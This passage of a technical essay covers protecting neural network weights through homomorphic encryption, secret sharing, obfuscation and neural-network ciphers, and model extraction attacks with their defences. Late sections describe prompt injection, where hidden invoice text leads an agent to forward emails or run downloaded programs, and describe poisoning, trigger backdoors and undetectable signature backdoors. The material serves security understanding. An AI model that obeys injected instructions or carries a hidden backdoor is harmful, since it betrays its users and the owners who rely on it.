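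Encrypting only the weights, as Trask proposed, avoids this. One copy of the weights, encrypted under the owner's key, can serve every customer, and customers send readable prompts. This saves very little computation, though. The first layer multiplies encrypted weights by readable inputs, but its results are ciphertexts, so from the second layer on the host multiplies ciphertexts by ciphertexts.

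### Storing the encrypted weights

Cachemir's settings allow a calculation of how much space the encrypted weights would need. A ciphertext consists of two polynomials, each with 65,536 coefficients of up to 1,763 bits:

2 · 65,536 · 1,763 / 8 ≈ 28.9 million bytes

A ciphertext of about 29 megabytes holds 32,768 values, so each encrypted weight takes up about 880 bytes instead of two. Eight billion weights would need about 7 terabytes instead of 16 gigabytes. The host would need 39 B200 GPUs just to hold them in GPU memory.

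For weights packed this tightly, 7 terabytes is an upper bound. The 1,763 bits include the room that bootstrapping needs, and a stored weight does not have to go through bootstrapping. Cachemir multiplies by some of its weight matrices when the input has only four multiplications left. At that point, with Yu and colleagues' settings, the modulus is much smaller:

53 + 4·41 = 217 bits

A weight encrypted under that modulus takes up about 108 bytes, and the whole model about 870 gigabytes, which is still 54 times its original size. This is consistent with the hundreds of gigabytes that Yu and colleagues report for their readable weights, which need one polynomial instead of two.

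Other ways of packing the weights need far more space. Cerium's layout repeats the weights many times to save rotations, and Llama's encoded weights would fill 112 terabytes even unencrypted. Jayashankar and colleagues reduce this to 982 gigabytes because the repetition leaves runs of identical numbers in the encoded data, which the program can store once. Encryption would replace those runs with random-looking numbers, so the same compression would not work on encrypted weights.

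A host that can read the weights can also save memory by storing them unencoded and encoding them during the calculation. Fan and colleagues found that this encoding was the main bottleneck when they adapted THOR's method to Llama. Themis avoids much of the repeated encoding, which helped it finish in 366 seconds, compared with 1,652 for the adapted method. It used at most 59 gibibytes of GPU memory. A host that cannot read the weights must store every ciphertext in full.

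The size also slows the computation, because producing each token uses all the weights. At the unprotected transfer speed that Asad and Grunseid measured on a B200, transferring 870 gigabytes takes 17 seconds per token, and transferring 7 terabytes takes more than two minutes. The machine can transfer some of the weights while it calculates, but at 7 terabytes the transfers alone would take about as long as the arithmetic.

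### Specialised chips

Faster hardware could shorten these times. Intel's Heracles, a chip built for homomorphic encryption and presented in February 2026, performed seven basic operations between 1,074 and 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon processor. These speedups can't be directly offset against the 12,000-fold slowdown, because that figure compares encrypted with plaintext work on a GPU, while Heracles was compared with a general-purpose processor, which is very slow at encrypted arithmetic. Yu and colleagues found that an A100 GPU already performs most such operations 100 to 1,000 times faster than their server processor. Measuring Heracles's advantage over a GPU would require running the same operations with the same settings on both.

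Running a language model involves more than these seven operations. It also requires loading the weights and passing results between thousands of steps, and these parts may not speed up at all. Using a GPU made Cachemir about 158 times faster on a whole layer, which is below the upper end of the range for single operations. Jayashankar and colleagues argue that several earlier designs for encryption chips could not run Llama 3 8B, because they follow a fixed schedule and cannot fetch data that does not fit in their own memory. Those designs had been tested only in simulation. On smaller tasks, eight B200s running Cerium roughly matched one of the designs, CraterLake, and were 4.4 times slower than the fastest design.

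FHECore, another proposal from 2026, would instead add a circuit to the GPU for the arithmetic that CKKS uses. CKKS works with long whole numbers and remainders, whereas a GPU's Tensor Cores are built for the short numbers that ordinary networks use. With the extra circuit, an owner could rent out the same chips for encrypted and ordinary work, but a manufacturer would first have to decide that enough customers wanted it.

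### Secret sharing and the network

Secret sharing takes much less space to hide the weights. Suppose a share is eight bytes and each of three companies stores two shares of every weight, as in Dahl's scheme. Each company then needs 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. But secret sharing requires a lot of communication, as Dahl noted.

PUMA, a three-party system from 2023, took about five minutes to generate one token with the language model LLaMA-7B. BOLT, from 2024, combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption. According to Jayashankar and colleagues, it takes 91 seconds to run BERT-Base on 128 tokens, even when the machines are on the same local network. Cerium does the same task in 8.8 seconds without exchanging messages between parties, but it uses far more powerful hardware, eight B200 GPUs. BOLT also leaves the weights readable on the model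 owner's server, so it would not help an owner who distrusts that machine.

In Dahl's scheme, each company can add up all its products for one neuron before it sends anything, so it sends only one number per output of a weight matrix, however many weights the matrix contains. The weight matrices of Llama 3 8B have about 43,000 outputs per layer, or 1.4 million across all 32 layers. At eight bytes per number, each company sends roughly 11 megabytes per token at least, and 1.4 gigabytes for a prompt of 128 tokens. Computing the non-linear functions requires sending more data.

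The delay between machines can matter more than the volume of data, because the companies have to wait for each other's messages before taking the next step. If each layer needed 50 rounds of messages, a token would need 1,600. The waiting would add about a third of a second per token within one building, where a message might take 0.2 milliseconds, and 80 seconds between distant data centres with a delay of 50 milliseconds. An owner who wants quick answers therefore has to keep the companies' machines close together, which makes it easier for one operator or one intruder to reach all the shares.

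## Hiding the program itself

An owner can also try to encrypt the program that runs the network, so that nobody can change it or see how it works. The oldest way is to write a program that decrypts itself.

### Programs that decrypt themselves

A self-decrypting program has a short readable part, called a stub, and an encrypted part with everything else. When a user starts the program, the stub finds or requests the key, decrypts the rest into memory and jumps to the first instruction. Software companies use this method to protect against copying, and malware writers use it to get past scanners that look for known patterns in files. It keeps someone who has the file but does not run it from reading the encrypted code, and usually adds little more than a delay at start-up.

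As with encrypted models in phone apps, a thief can copy the decrypted instructions and weights from memory once the program is running. A stricter method decrypts each piece just before use and erases it afterwards, though a thief could still collect the pieces one at a time. This method can work for a licence check that runs once, but at the speed measured for CryptoTensors, it would add about three seconds per token to a 16-gigabyte language model.

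### Instruction-set randomisation

Instruction-set randomisation (ISR) defends against code injection, where an attacker uses a flaw to insert their own instructions into a running program. It keeps the program's instructions encoded even in memory. *Countering Code-Injection Attacks With Instruction-Set Randomization* (Kc, Keromytis and Prevelakis, 2003) proposed giving each running program its own secret key, which the processor uses to decode instructions just before executing them.

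Suppose the key is 01100110 and the program contains the instruction 00000101. Memory holds the combination of the two:

00000101 ⊕ 01100110 = 01100011

The processor combines the encoded instruction with the key again and gets the original instruction. An intruder who doesn't know the key injects a plain 00000101. The processor decodes that to 01100011, which is a different instruction or an invalid one, and the program soon crashes without giving the intruder control. A real key must be much longer than eight bits, or the intruder could try every possible key.

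Ordinary processors cannot decode instructions this way, so early versions did it in software. *Randomized instruction set emulation* used Valgrind, a tool that translates a program's instructions as it runs, and Portokalidis and Keromytis's *Fast and Practical Instruction-Set Randomization for Commodity Systems* used a similar tool. Decoding in software slows the program. Columbia Technology Ventures, which licenses the university's inventions and is selling this technology, says that a hardware version is several times faster than the software ones and has "virtually zero performance overhead". The inventors tested the hardware version on a prototype processor.

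Interest in ISR has since faded. According to *Execution Integrity with In-Place Encryption*, processors gained a simpler defence against injected code, which is to block execution of anything stored in memory meant for data. Attackers moved on to code reuse, which chains together fragments of the program's own instructions. These fragments decode correctly, so basic ISR does not stop the attack. The paper's system, Scylla, extends ISR by hiding the fragments' locations and restricting the order in which they can run.

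ISR would do little for a neural network. The weights are data, so ISR leaves them readable. It also doesn't stop a malicious pickle file, which calls functions already on the machine and injects no machine code. Simple ISR on a GPU wouldn't stop the sabotage in GPUBreach either, because an attacker who knows the library can still change a chosen instruction by flipping bits of its encoded form, as in the earlier example of the encrypted weight. An attacker who can read the encoded library could also recover the key by combining it with the library's public copy.

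### Obfuscation

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. With homomorphic encryption, the host in the earlier toy example got the ciphertext (160, 191) and needed someone with the key to decrypt it to 7. An obfuscated version of the neuron would take (5, 4) and return a plain 7 to anyone who ran it. The owner could give it to a customer, who could then use it without the owner's help.

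A thief who copies an obfuscated model gets a working model, because obfuscation can only hide how the model produces its answers. To stop the thief from using it, the owner would have to add a licence check to the program and rely on the obfuscation to prevent the thief from removing the check.

Everyday obfuscation tools rename variables, add useless instructions and complicate the order of steps. This slows down anyone reading the code, but such tools have often failed to protect secrets. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, cite a 2021 contest for programs that hide a secret in their own code. Contestants submitted 97 programs, and attackers broke every one before the contest ended.

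### Why no method can obfuscate every program

Ideally, an obfuscated program would be a "virtual black box", meaning that someone with the code could efficiently work out nothing more than they could by feeding the program inputs and looking at the outputs. In 2001 Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for all programs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010) is the full version of their paper.

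The core of the proof uses two small programs that share two long random numbers, α and β:

- Program C returns β if its input is α, and 0 for every other input.
- Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the answer is β. Otherwise it returns 0.

Someone who can only send inputs to C will never guess α, so every answer they get is 0. They cannot get a 1 from D either, because they would need to give it a program that turns α into β, and they know neither number. They therefore cannot tell C from a program that always returns 0.

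Someone with the obfuscated code of C can give it to D. The code still works however scrambled it is, so D runs it and returns 1. Given the code of a program that always returns 0, D would return 0. The code therefore reveals something that the inputs and outputs could not. Barak and colleagues then combine C and D into a single program. They also build programs whose entire source code a reader can quickly reconstruct from any version that behaves the same, though someone with only black-box access learns practically nothing about it.

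The result also holds when the obfuscated program may make occasional mistakes. Under widely believed assumptions, it even holds for threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers. A threshold gate adds up weighted inputs and returns 1 if the total is high enough, so these circuits are in effect shallow neural networks. So no method can turn every neural network into a virtual black box.

Some methods may therefore still work on the networks people use. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and a model that classifies photographs does not normally contain a program designed to reveal its own secrets. But even a perfect black box would not always hide the weights. As in the ShadowNet example, anyone who can choose the example neuron's inputs can calculate its weights from the outputs.

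The proof also applies only to software. *HOP* (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, 2017) uses protected hardware to achieve a strong form of obfuscation. The owner then has to trust a chip again, with the risks that attacks such as TEE.fail exposed.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker goals that their proof does not rule out. The most important is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated program came from.

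For example, these two formulas always give the same result:

(x + y)² − (x − y)² and 4xy

The formulas (x + y)² − (x − y)² and 4xy always give the same result. For x = 5 and y = 4, the first gives 81 − 1 = 80 and the second gives 4·5·4 = 80. If the owner writes each as a program, pads the shorter one to the length of the longer, and applies indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to either, a reader can't tell which formula the owner started with. Simplifying every program to a standard form, such as 4xy here, would have the same effect, but the standard form of a large program can be too long to write down. iO instead produces a program that only looks like a standard form to anyone with limited computing power.

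Researchers found the first plausible construction only in 2013. Most designs over the following years relied on new assumptions, and many went through repeated cycles of attack and repair. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, were the first to base iO on problems that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. They later reduced the number of assumptions from four to three:

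- Nobody can efficiently solve a large system of equations in which a small, random fraction of the answers are wrong. This resembles learning with errors, but most equations are exact and the few errors can be of any size.
- A simple function can stretch a short random string into a longer one that still looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
- A particular problem on elliptic curves, which cryptographers have used since 2004, is hard.

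Their construction first builds functional encryption, in which each key reveals only the result of one calculation on the encrypted data, and then converts it into iO. A quantum computer could break the scheme because of the third assumption. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write that it is still unknown whether iO can withstand quantum computers, and that many of the newer assumptions proposed for this purpose have failed.

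### What iO would do for a network's weights

iO hides the choice between programs that do exactly the same thing, which may be of little use to a model owner. Suppose a network applies ReLU to the neuron's output and multiplies the result by 4. The owner could double the neuron's weights to (6, −4) and multiply by 2 instead. For the input (5, 4), both versions give 28:

4·7 = 28 and 2·14 = 28

The two versions give the same output on every input, so indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would hide which one the owner used. But either version would be useful to a thief, and the definition of iO does not guarantee that the thief can't recover one of them.

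A stronger argument for iO is that it hides the network's weights if some other program of the same size behaves exactly like the network and reveals nothing useful about them. The obfuscated network looks the same as an obfuscated copy of that program, and the copy cannot reveal more than the program it came from. The owner doesn't have to find the other program. In this sense iO is as good as any obfuscation of that size can be. But such a program may not exist for a given network, and without one the owner has no guarantee that the weights are hidden.

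The two programs must also produce exactly the same output for every input. Computers round fractions, so adding the same products in a different order can slightly change a network's output, and iO's guarantee then no longer applies.

A more promising use is to obfuscate only the final decryption. Sora and Enrico's *MachinaIO*, a proposal for a research team at the Ethereum Foundation, uses homomorphic encryption for the main calculation and puts the secret key in a small obfuscated program. The program decrypts a result only if it comes with a valid proof that the host did the agreed calculation. This would solve two problems from the section on encrypted weights. Nobody would have to hold the key, and a host could not get an encrypted weight decrypted by submitting it as an output, because it would have no valid proof. The system would still need all the computation that homomorphic encryption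 requires, plus more to make the proof.

### How far iO is from practical use

Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, welcomed the theory behind the 2020 construction but warned that simple calculations would take several days. The Ethereum Foundation team, now called Machina iO, has since produced some of the few measurements. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, the Zero Knowledge podcast's notes on an interview with the team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte program. Four input bits allow only 16 possible inputs, so a table of the answers would take up a few bytes and hide the program's workings completely.

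Even those six hours did not produce full obfuscation. In a talk on *Diamond iO*, the team's scheme, Suegami (2025) said that the software at the time hid a key stored in the program but not the program itself, left out the last step needed for true iO, and used settings that may have been too weak to be secure.

*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025), the paper behind the scheme, speeds up the conversion from functional encryption to iO. Older methods rerun the encryption procedure for every input bit. *Diamond iO* estimates that multiplying matrices instead makes the conversion at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. The version revised in June 2026 still describes iO as "far from practical". By the paper's estimates, the conversion now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the total running time, so even if it took just one nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take more than 10²⁴ seconds,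 or about two million times the age of the universe.

The team's implementation accepted only a few input bits in mid-2025. PSE's 2026 roadmap, *Machina iO*, sets a goal of at least 64 bits by the third quarter and lists the planned work as 10 percent complete. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, so 64 bits would hold a prompt of three tokens. The obfuscated decryption program needs an even larger input, because the proofs it must check are over 10 kilobytes (80,000 bits) long.

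### Building a cipher out of a neural network

Researchers have also tried the reverse, putting a cipher inside a network so that it could decrypt its own inputs or check that a user is authorised. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports this work. Schneier (2025) drew attention to an early version in *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems*.

Training a network on examples of AES does not work, because a good cipher leaves no pattern to learn. The network memorises the examples and fails on new ones. But AES consists of small steps on bits, and a designer can build each step by hand from ReLUs. The first step combines each input bit x with a key bit k, giving 1 if they differ and 0 if they match:

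ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x)

This is correct for zeros and ones. A network accepts any number, though, and an attacker can send inputs slightly above and below zero:

| Key bit | Result for input 0.1 | Result for input −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The attacker needs to see only the final ciphertext, after all ten rounds of AES-128. If the key bit is 0, both inputs pass the same value to the rest of the network, so the two ciphertexts are identical. If it is 1, they usually differ. The attacker repeats this for each of the 128 bits. Gerault and colleagues recovered the key every time, and a sample run published with their code needed 512 pairs of inputs.

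An obvious defence is to clip every input to the range from 0 to 1, so that −0.1 becomes 0. Shamir, in his slides on *Deep Neural Cryptography*, explains why this fails. AES next replaces each group of eight bits using a fixed table. In the network, an output bit of the table stays still under a slight change of input if its value is 0, and moves if its value is 1. All eight stay still only when the table's output is 00000000, which happens for exactly one input, 01010010. The attacker tries different input bytes until the ciphertext stops moving. If that happens at 11000001, the key byte is:

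11000001 ⊕ 01010010 = 10010011

There are 256 possible bytes for each of 16 positions, so 4,096 tests are enough for the whole key.

The proposed remedy adds two parts to the network. The first rounds every input below a third to 0 and every input above two thirds to 1. ReLUs can't produce a sudden jump, so inputs between those limits still come out as fractions, and the second part, a mask, sets the entire output to zero if any input is in that range. For other inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1, the output is the ordinary ciphertext of the rounded input, reduced by an amount that the attacker could calculate without the key. The attacker therefore learns nothing more from such inputs than from zeros and ones.

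This protection adds very little running time. In the benchmarks published with *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026), it slowed the encryption of a single 16-byte block by 2.8 percent and of 10,000 blocks by 0.3 percent. The cipher itself takes more time. In a test with the language model GPT-2 Large, decrypting 10,000 blocks took 2 percent of the total time, a share described in the benchmark as negligible. But in another test, on 2,048 tokens, the cipher took 6.2 milliseconds and GPT-2 Large took 30.1, so the cipher would add about a fifth to the model's running time. For Llama 3.1 8B, it would add about 0.3 percent.

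The security proof treats the network's inputs as exact real numbers, but computers store only a limited set of values, as a reader of Schneier's post pointed out in 2025. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (September 2026), Kim and Lee found an input value that the protected network fails to round to 0 or 1 because of this limited precision. They used it to recover the first round key of AES-128, which is the whole key, in 128 queries. The attack worked in all four number formats they tried, including the more precise ones. Forcing inputs into the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding step blocks the attack, but nobody has yet proved that the repaired network is secure on a real computer.

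The remedy is also meant to stop only attackers who send inputs and read outputs. The key is fed to the network as extra inputs, which Shamir assumes the attacker cannot see or change. A host operator who can read GPU memory would find the key there, along with the network's weights.

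## Attacks that encrypting the model does not stop

Anyone allowed to query the example neuron can work out its weights from its answers. The input (1, 0) gives 3·1 − 2·0 = 3, which is the first weight, and the input (0, 1) gives −2, which is the second. Encrypting the file, running the neuron inside a TEE or keeping its weights as ciphertexts throughout does not change these answers, because paying users need them to be correct.

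This is the simplest case of model extraction. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, list obfuscated models and encrypted inference as possible targets. They compare extraction to a chosen-plaintext attack on a cipher, in which the attacker chooses the messages to be encrypted and tries to work out the key. Designers of neural networks aim for accuracy rather than the resistance to such attacks that cryptographers spent decades building into ciphers.

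### Finding the bends

In a larger network, the attacker sees only the combined effect of many neurons. ReLU makes it possible to separate them. The output of a ReLU network follows straight lines that bend only where some neuron's sum crosses zero. Suppose a network combines the example neuron with a second one, whose weights are (1, 1):

f = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

An attacker who sees only f can recover the first neuron like this:

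1. Find a bend. With x₂ held at 3, the output near x₁ = 0 follows the line 3 + x₁, and near x₁ = 4 it follows 7x₁ − 9. The slopes differ, so there is a bend somewhere between. The two lines cross at x₁ = 2, where both give 5. A query at (2, 3) also returns 5, which confirms the bend.
2. Measure the bend in each direction. The attacker takes one step to either side, adds the two outputs and subtracts twice the middle one. For x₁ this gives 12 + 4 − 10 = 6, and for x₂ it gives 6 + 8 − 10 = 4. The second neuron cancels out because its own output doesn't bend here. The two weights are therefore in the proportion 3 to 2.
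3. Compare the signs. A step in both inputs at once gives 9 + 3 − 10 = 2. Weights with the same sign would have given 6 + 4 = 10, so one is positive and the other negative.
4. Choose between (3, −2) and (−3, 2) by working out on which side of the bend the neuron is active.

Only the proportions of the weights matter, since 2·ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) equals ReLU(6x₁ − 4x₂). Once the attacker has every neuron in the first layer, they can calculate that layer's outputs and attack the second layer as if it were the first. Real attacks use much smaller steps than this example, so that no other neuron switches on or off along the way.

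### How large a network attackers have copied

Carlini and colleagues extracted a network with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, but it had only one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). Deeper networks proved much harder. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported extracting one with 1.2 million parameters and eight hidden layers, but *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that their experiment assumed the attacker already knew the size of every weight and had to find only whether each was positive or negative. The 2025 paper says complete attacks had rarely got past the third hidden layer.

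Liu and colleagues then carried out complete attacks on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. When they doubled the width to 16 neurons, the attack stopped at the seventh layer, because small numerical errors in each recovered layer carry over into the next.

These attacks assumed that the attacker knew the number and width of the layers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed that assumption by trying one width after another. If the guess for a layer is too large by three, the weights recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. An owner therefore can't rely on hiding the architecture. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, extracted models using only the class the network chose for each input,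 rather than its exact outputs.

| Attack | Network | What the attacker had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | One hidden layer of 128 neurons | Exact outputs and the architecture | Near-exact copy after about 3 million queries |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight hidden layers of 8 | Exact outputs and the architecture | Near-exact on 73% of inputs, after over 900 million queries and 19.5 hours |
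| Shen and colleagues | Two hidden layers of 64 | Exact outputs only | Near-exact copy in 44 minutes or 2.5 hours, depending on the method |
| Ito, Miura and Todo | Four or six hidden layers of 16 | Class labels | Same answer on over 98% of random inputs |

The largest network that Shen and colleagues list has about 55,000 parameters. A language model with 8 billion weights is about 145,000 times larger, and size is only one obstacle to using these attacks on it. The attacks need to change an input by a tiny amount, but a user of a language model can only swap one token for another. Most of the attacks also need outputs with 64-bit precision, which few services return.

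Many language models also use smooth functions in place of ReLU, so their outputs have no sharp bends. Carlini and colleagues considered the use of ReLU the one assumption their attack could not do without. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (2025), a talk abstract from Nanyang Technological University, announces an attack on networks that use any of several smooth functions that become nearly straight outside a narrow range. Theorists have also begun to study how to extract attention layers, but *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) describes its own setting as simplified and without immediate implications. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) seems right that, for now, recovering all the parameters of a model with billions of them is impractical.

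If a service returns the scores an encrypted model gives to possible next tokens, attackers can still work out how many numbers the model uses to represent a token and recover its final layer up to a rotation. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes NightVision, which also estimates depth and total size from response times. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, its size estimates were off by about 53 percent on average, so a model with 8 billion might appear to have 4 or 12 billion.

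### Train to Defend

Extraction relies on telling neurons apart. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, tried to prevent this by making neurons alike. During training, they add a penalty that grows with the difference between the weights of neurons in the same layer. If two neurons switch on at the same point, the attacker measures their combined bend. With the weights (3, −2) and (3, −1), and the output multipliers 2 and 1, the attacker would get

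2·(3, −2) + 1·(3, −1) = (9, −5)

which has the proportions of neither neuron. The penalty applies only during training, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

Kurian and Aysu tested 13 small networks that an existing attack could extract in 14 minutes to 4 hours. After retraining with the penalty, the attack could not extract any of them within the 48-hour limit. On the seven networks trained on real images, accuracy rose or fell by less than one percentage point.

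The paper's explanation of the defence is weaker than its result, because its example uses two identical neurons. Mixing identical neurons does not hinder the attacker: 2·(3, −2) + 1·(3, −2) = (9, −6), which still has the proportions 3 to −2. They also behave like a single neuron, so the attacker loses nothing by merging them. For the defence to work, the neurons must be similar but not identical, and they must switch together at the exact points the attacker tests.

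Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, tested whether a small step around a bend switches several neurons at once. They made about 1.6 million test steps in six protected networks. At the three smallest step sizes, no step switched more than one first-layer neuron. The defence had instead worked because the existing attack sorted its measurements incorrectly. An attacker measures each neuron at several bends and has to group the measurements by neuron. The existing attack assigned two measurements to the same neuron if about ten of the 784 weights agreed in proportion. Similar neurons easily met this condition, so the attack put all of them into one group.

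Wu and colleagues replaced the sorting rule with SimBreak, which compares all the measured weights and the bias. Recovery of the first layer rose from 0 to 100 percent on all six networks. They recovered the weights only up to scale and sign, and did not extract a whole model. Similar neurons can make the signs harder to determine, so the defence may still hinder that step. Kurian and Aysu had argued that protecting the first layer protects the rest, but SimBreak can recover the proportions of that layer's weights.

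Kurian and Aysu conceded that their method does not improve theoretical security. In NC State's press release, *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, Aysu says that attackers eventually find a way around security measures. He also says that attacks of this kind "are already happening", but the release gives no example outside research.

An owner could also round the outputs, which hides the small differences that the attack measures. Wu and colleagues cite work by Noman and colleagues showing that an attacker can compensate by taking larger steps.

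### Copying the answers

A thief who wants a useful model doesn't need the original weights. In distillation, the thief sends the original model many ordinary questions and trains another model to give similar answers. The copy can have a different architecture, and the answers can be plain text, so distillation works on models far too large to extract exactly. However, the copy is usually weaker than the original and resembles it only on the kinds of question the thief asked.

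According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), by 2020 researchers had copied language classifiers using random queries and had attacked commercial translation systems. The paper addresses thieves who spread their queries over many accounts. If a service allows 10,000 queries per account, a thief with 1,000 accounts can collect 10 million answers without exceeding the limit on any account.

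Some kinds of encryption make distillation harder to notice. A service that can read its users' questions can look for accounts that work through a subject systematically, or that send the strange inputs needed for exact extraction. If users encrypt their inputs homomorphically, the service receives only ciphertexts, so it can count the questions but can't check them for these patterns.

A model on a customer's own machine lacks even that protection. Pei, Liu and Liu (2026) note in *LymphNode* that the customer can query it without limit and copy its behaviour while the stored file stays encrypted. They propose building an access check into the network. By default, the network adds noise to its intermediate results, which ruins its answers. An authorised user makes tiny changes to the input that encode a secret 32-bit credential, and the network then cancels the noise.

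About one random input in 4.3 billion would pass this check by chance. Liu and colleagues' largest attack used over 900 million queries, so that margin is thin on a device with no query limit. The scheme also relies on the attacker having no valid credential and being unable to read the running program's memory. It therefore stops an outsider who gains access to the device's interface, but a licensed customer can still send unlimited queries and train a copy of the model on the outputs.

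### Harmful inputs

Attackers can also make an encrypted model give a wrong answer by using an input called an adversarial example. Suppose the example neuron is a spam filter that blocks a message when its output is positive. A message with the features (5, 4) scores 7, so the filter blocks it. The spammer rewrites the message until its features are (3, 5), which score 9 − 10 = −1, so the filter lets it through.

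In a large network, the changes to the input can be too small for a person to notice. With 10,000 inputs and weights of about 1, moving each input by 0.01 in the direction that increases the weighted sum raises it by about 100.

The toy homomorphic scheme makes the same mistake as the unencrypted filter. With the encrypted weights (12, 115) and (25, 154), the host calculates:

3·(12, 115) + 5·(25, 154) = (161, 1115) → (161, 115)

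The key holder decrypts this as 115 − 7·161 = −1012 → −12, or −1.2, which rounds to −1. The encryption has worked correctly, but the spam is still delivered. A proof that the host did the agreed calculation would also pass.

Keeping the weights secret helps a little against adversarial examples, which Carlini and colleagues note are easy to make for someone who can read the weights. Without the weights, an attacker has to search by trial and error, or train a copy of the model and look for inputs that fool the copy. Those inputs often fool the original as well.

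AI agents face a more serious version of this problem. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send emails, change files or run programs. It receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one sequence of tokens, and has no reliable way to tell which words it should obey. An attacker can send an invoice containing an instruction in white text to forward the user's latest emails to an outside address. If the agent complies, every protection described so far still works as designed. The weights are unaltered, the signature is valid, the attestation report correctly names the approved software, and the emails may leave over an encrypted connection.

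The hidden text can also tell the agent to download a program and run it. Encoding a program's instructions in memory would not prevent this, because the agent starts the new program in the normal way and the system would encode it like any other. If the agent's tools run in the same confidential virtual machine as the model, the attacker's program may be able to read the decrypted weights. The virtual machine's isolation also stops the host operator's security software from seeing what happens inside it. An owner can limit the damage by running the tools on a separate machine that has no keys or weights, and by restricting which addresses the agent can contact, but neither measure involves encrypting the model.

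### Faults and people inside the wall

Some models are already compromised when the owner encrypts them. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training data, for instance by publishing web pages that a developer later collects. These examples can teach the model something false or create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger.

The example neuron could have a backdoor in the form of a third weight, −50, on an input that is normally 0. With weights (3, −2, −50), the inputs (5, 4, 0) still give 7, so ordinary tests find nothing wrong. If an attacker sets the third input to 1, the output drops to −43. An owner who doesn't know about the third weight will encrypt and sign it along with the others, and authenticated encryption will then protect the backdoor from alteration too.

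Insiders can get round encryption more directly. Someone who holds the master key can decrypt the file. The owner can split that key between several people, but an engineer who can change the serving software may not need it. The broker normally sends the key only to software whose measurement is on its approved list. If the engineer can also update that list, they can add the altered software's measurement, and the broker will send the key to the altered software.

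With attestation, the owner has to trust the people who approve the software instead of the people who run the machines. This is an improvement if each approval needs two people and leaves a public record, because there are far fewer approvals to watch than machines. If one person can approve a change in secret, attestation gives the owner little protection against that person.

### Secrecy and inspection

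Encryption also stops customers and outside inspectors from finding faults in a model's weights. SRI's *A new security threat to AI models* describes MaleficNet, a method that researchers from SRI, the Swiss Data Science Center and Sapienza University of Rome developed for hiding malware in a network's weights.

MaleficNet spreads each bit of the malware over many weights. Take four weights, (0.30, 0.31, −0.20, −0.21), and the secret pattern (+, −, +, −). To hide a 1, the attacker adds 0.01 times the pattern, giving (0.31, 0.30, −0.19, −0.22). To read it back, they apply the pattern's signs to the weights and add up:

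0.31 − 0.30 − 0.19 + 0.22 = 0.04

A positive total means 1. Subtracting the pattern would have given −0.04, which means 0. These four weights were chosen to cancel out without the hidden bit. Real weights don't cancel so neatly, so MaleficNet uses much longer patterns and an error-correcting code to repair misread bits. SRI reports that the altered models lost little or no performance, and that neither malware scanners nor statistical tests detected the malware. But weights can't run by themselves, so the attacker also needs a program on the victim's machine, such as code hidden in the model file, to extract and start the malware.

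If scanners miss the malware in readable weights, encrypting the weights removes little protection against this attack today. The loss would be greater if researchers found a better test, because outsiders could not run it on the encrypted models already in use.

Encrypting a model prevents its customers from reading the network to look for backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest developer can build a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will find. The network checks whether its input contains a valid digital signature and, if it does, gives the developer's chosen answer, so finding a trigger by sending inputs would mean forging a signature. Someone who could read the network might notice the signature check, but the user of an encrypted model can only send inputs, which is the situation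 the proof covers.

For some simple types of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who can read all the weights, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Inspecting the weights can find some backdoors, but a clean result doesn't prove that a model has none.

An owner can reply that a model can be kept secret and still be inspected, as long as the inspection happens before encryption or inside a TEE. In the first case, an independent inspector examines the readable weights and signs their hash, and the owner then encrypts the weights. When the model loads, the attested software calculates and reports the hash of the decrypted weights, so the customer can check that this is the model the inspector saw. The owner has to trust the inspector with the weights.

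In the second case, the inspector sends a scanning program into a TEE that contains the decrypted model, and only the verdict leaves the TEE. The inspector never sees the weights, but the owner must make sure the program can't leak them in a long report. The customer must trust the chip. If the owner also controls the server, they now have a motive to attack the chip, and could use a stolen attestation key to sign a verdict for a scan that never ran.

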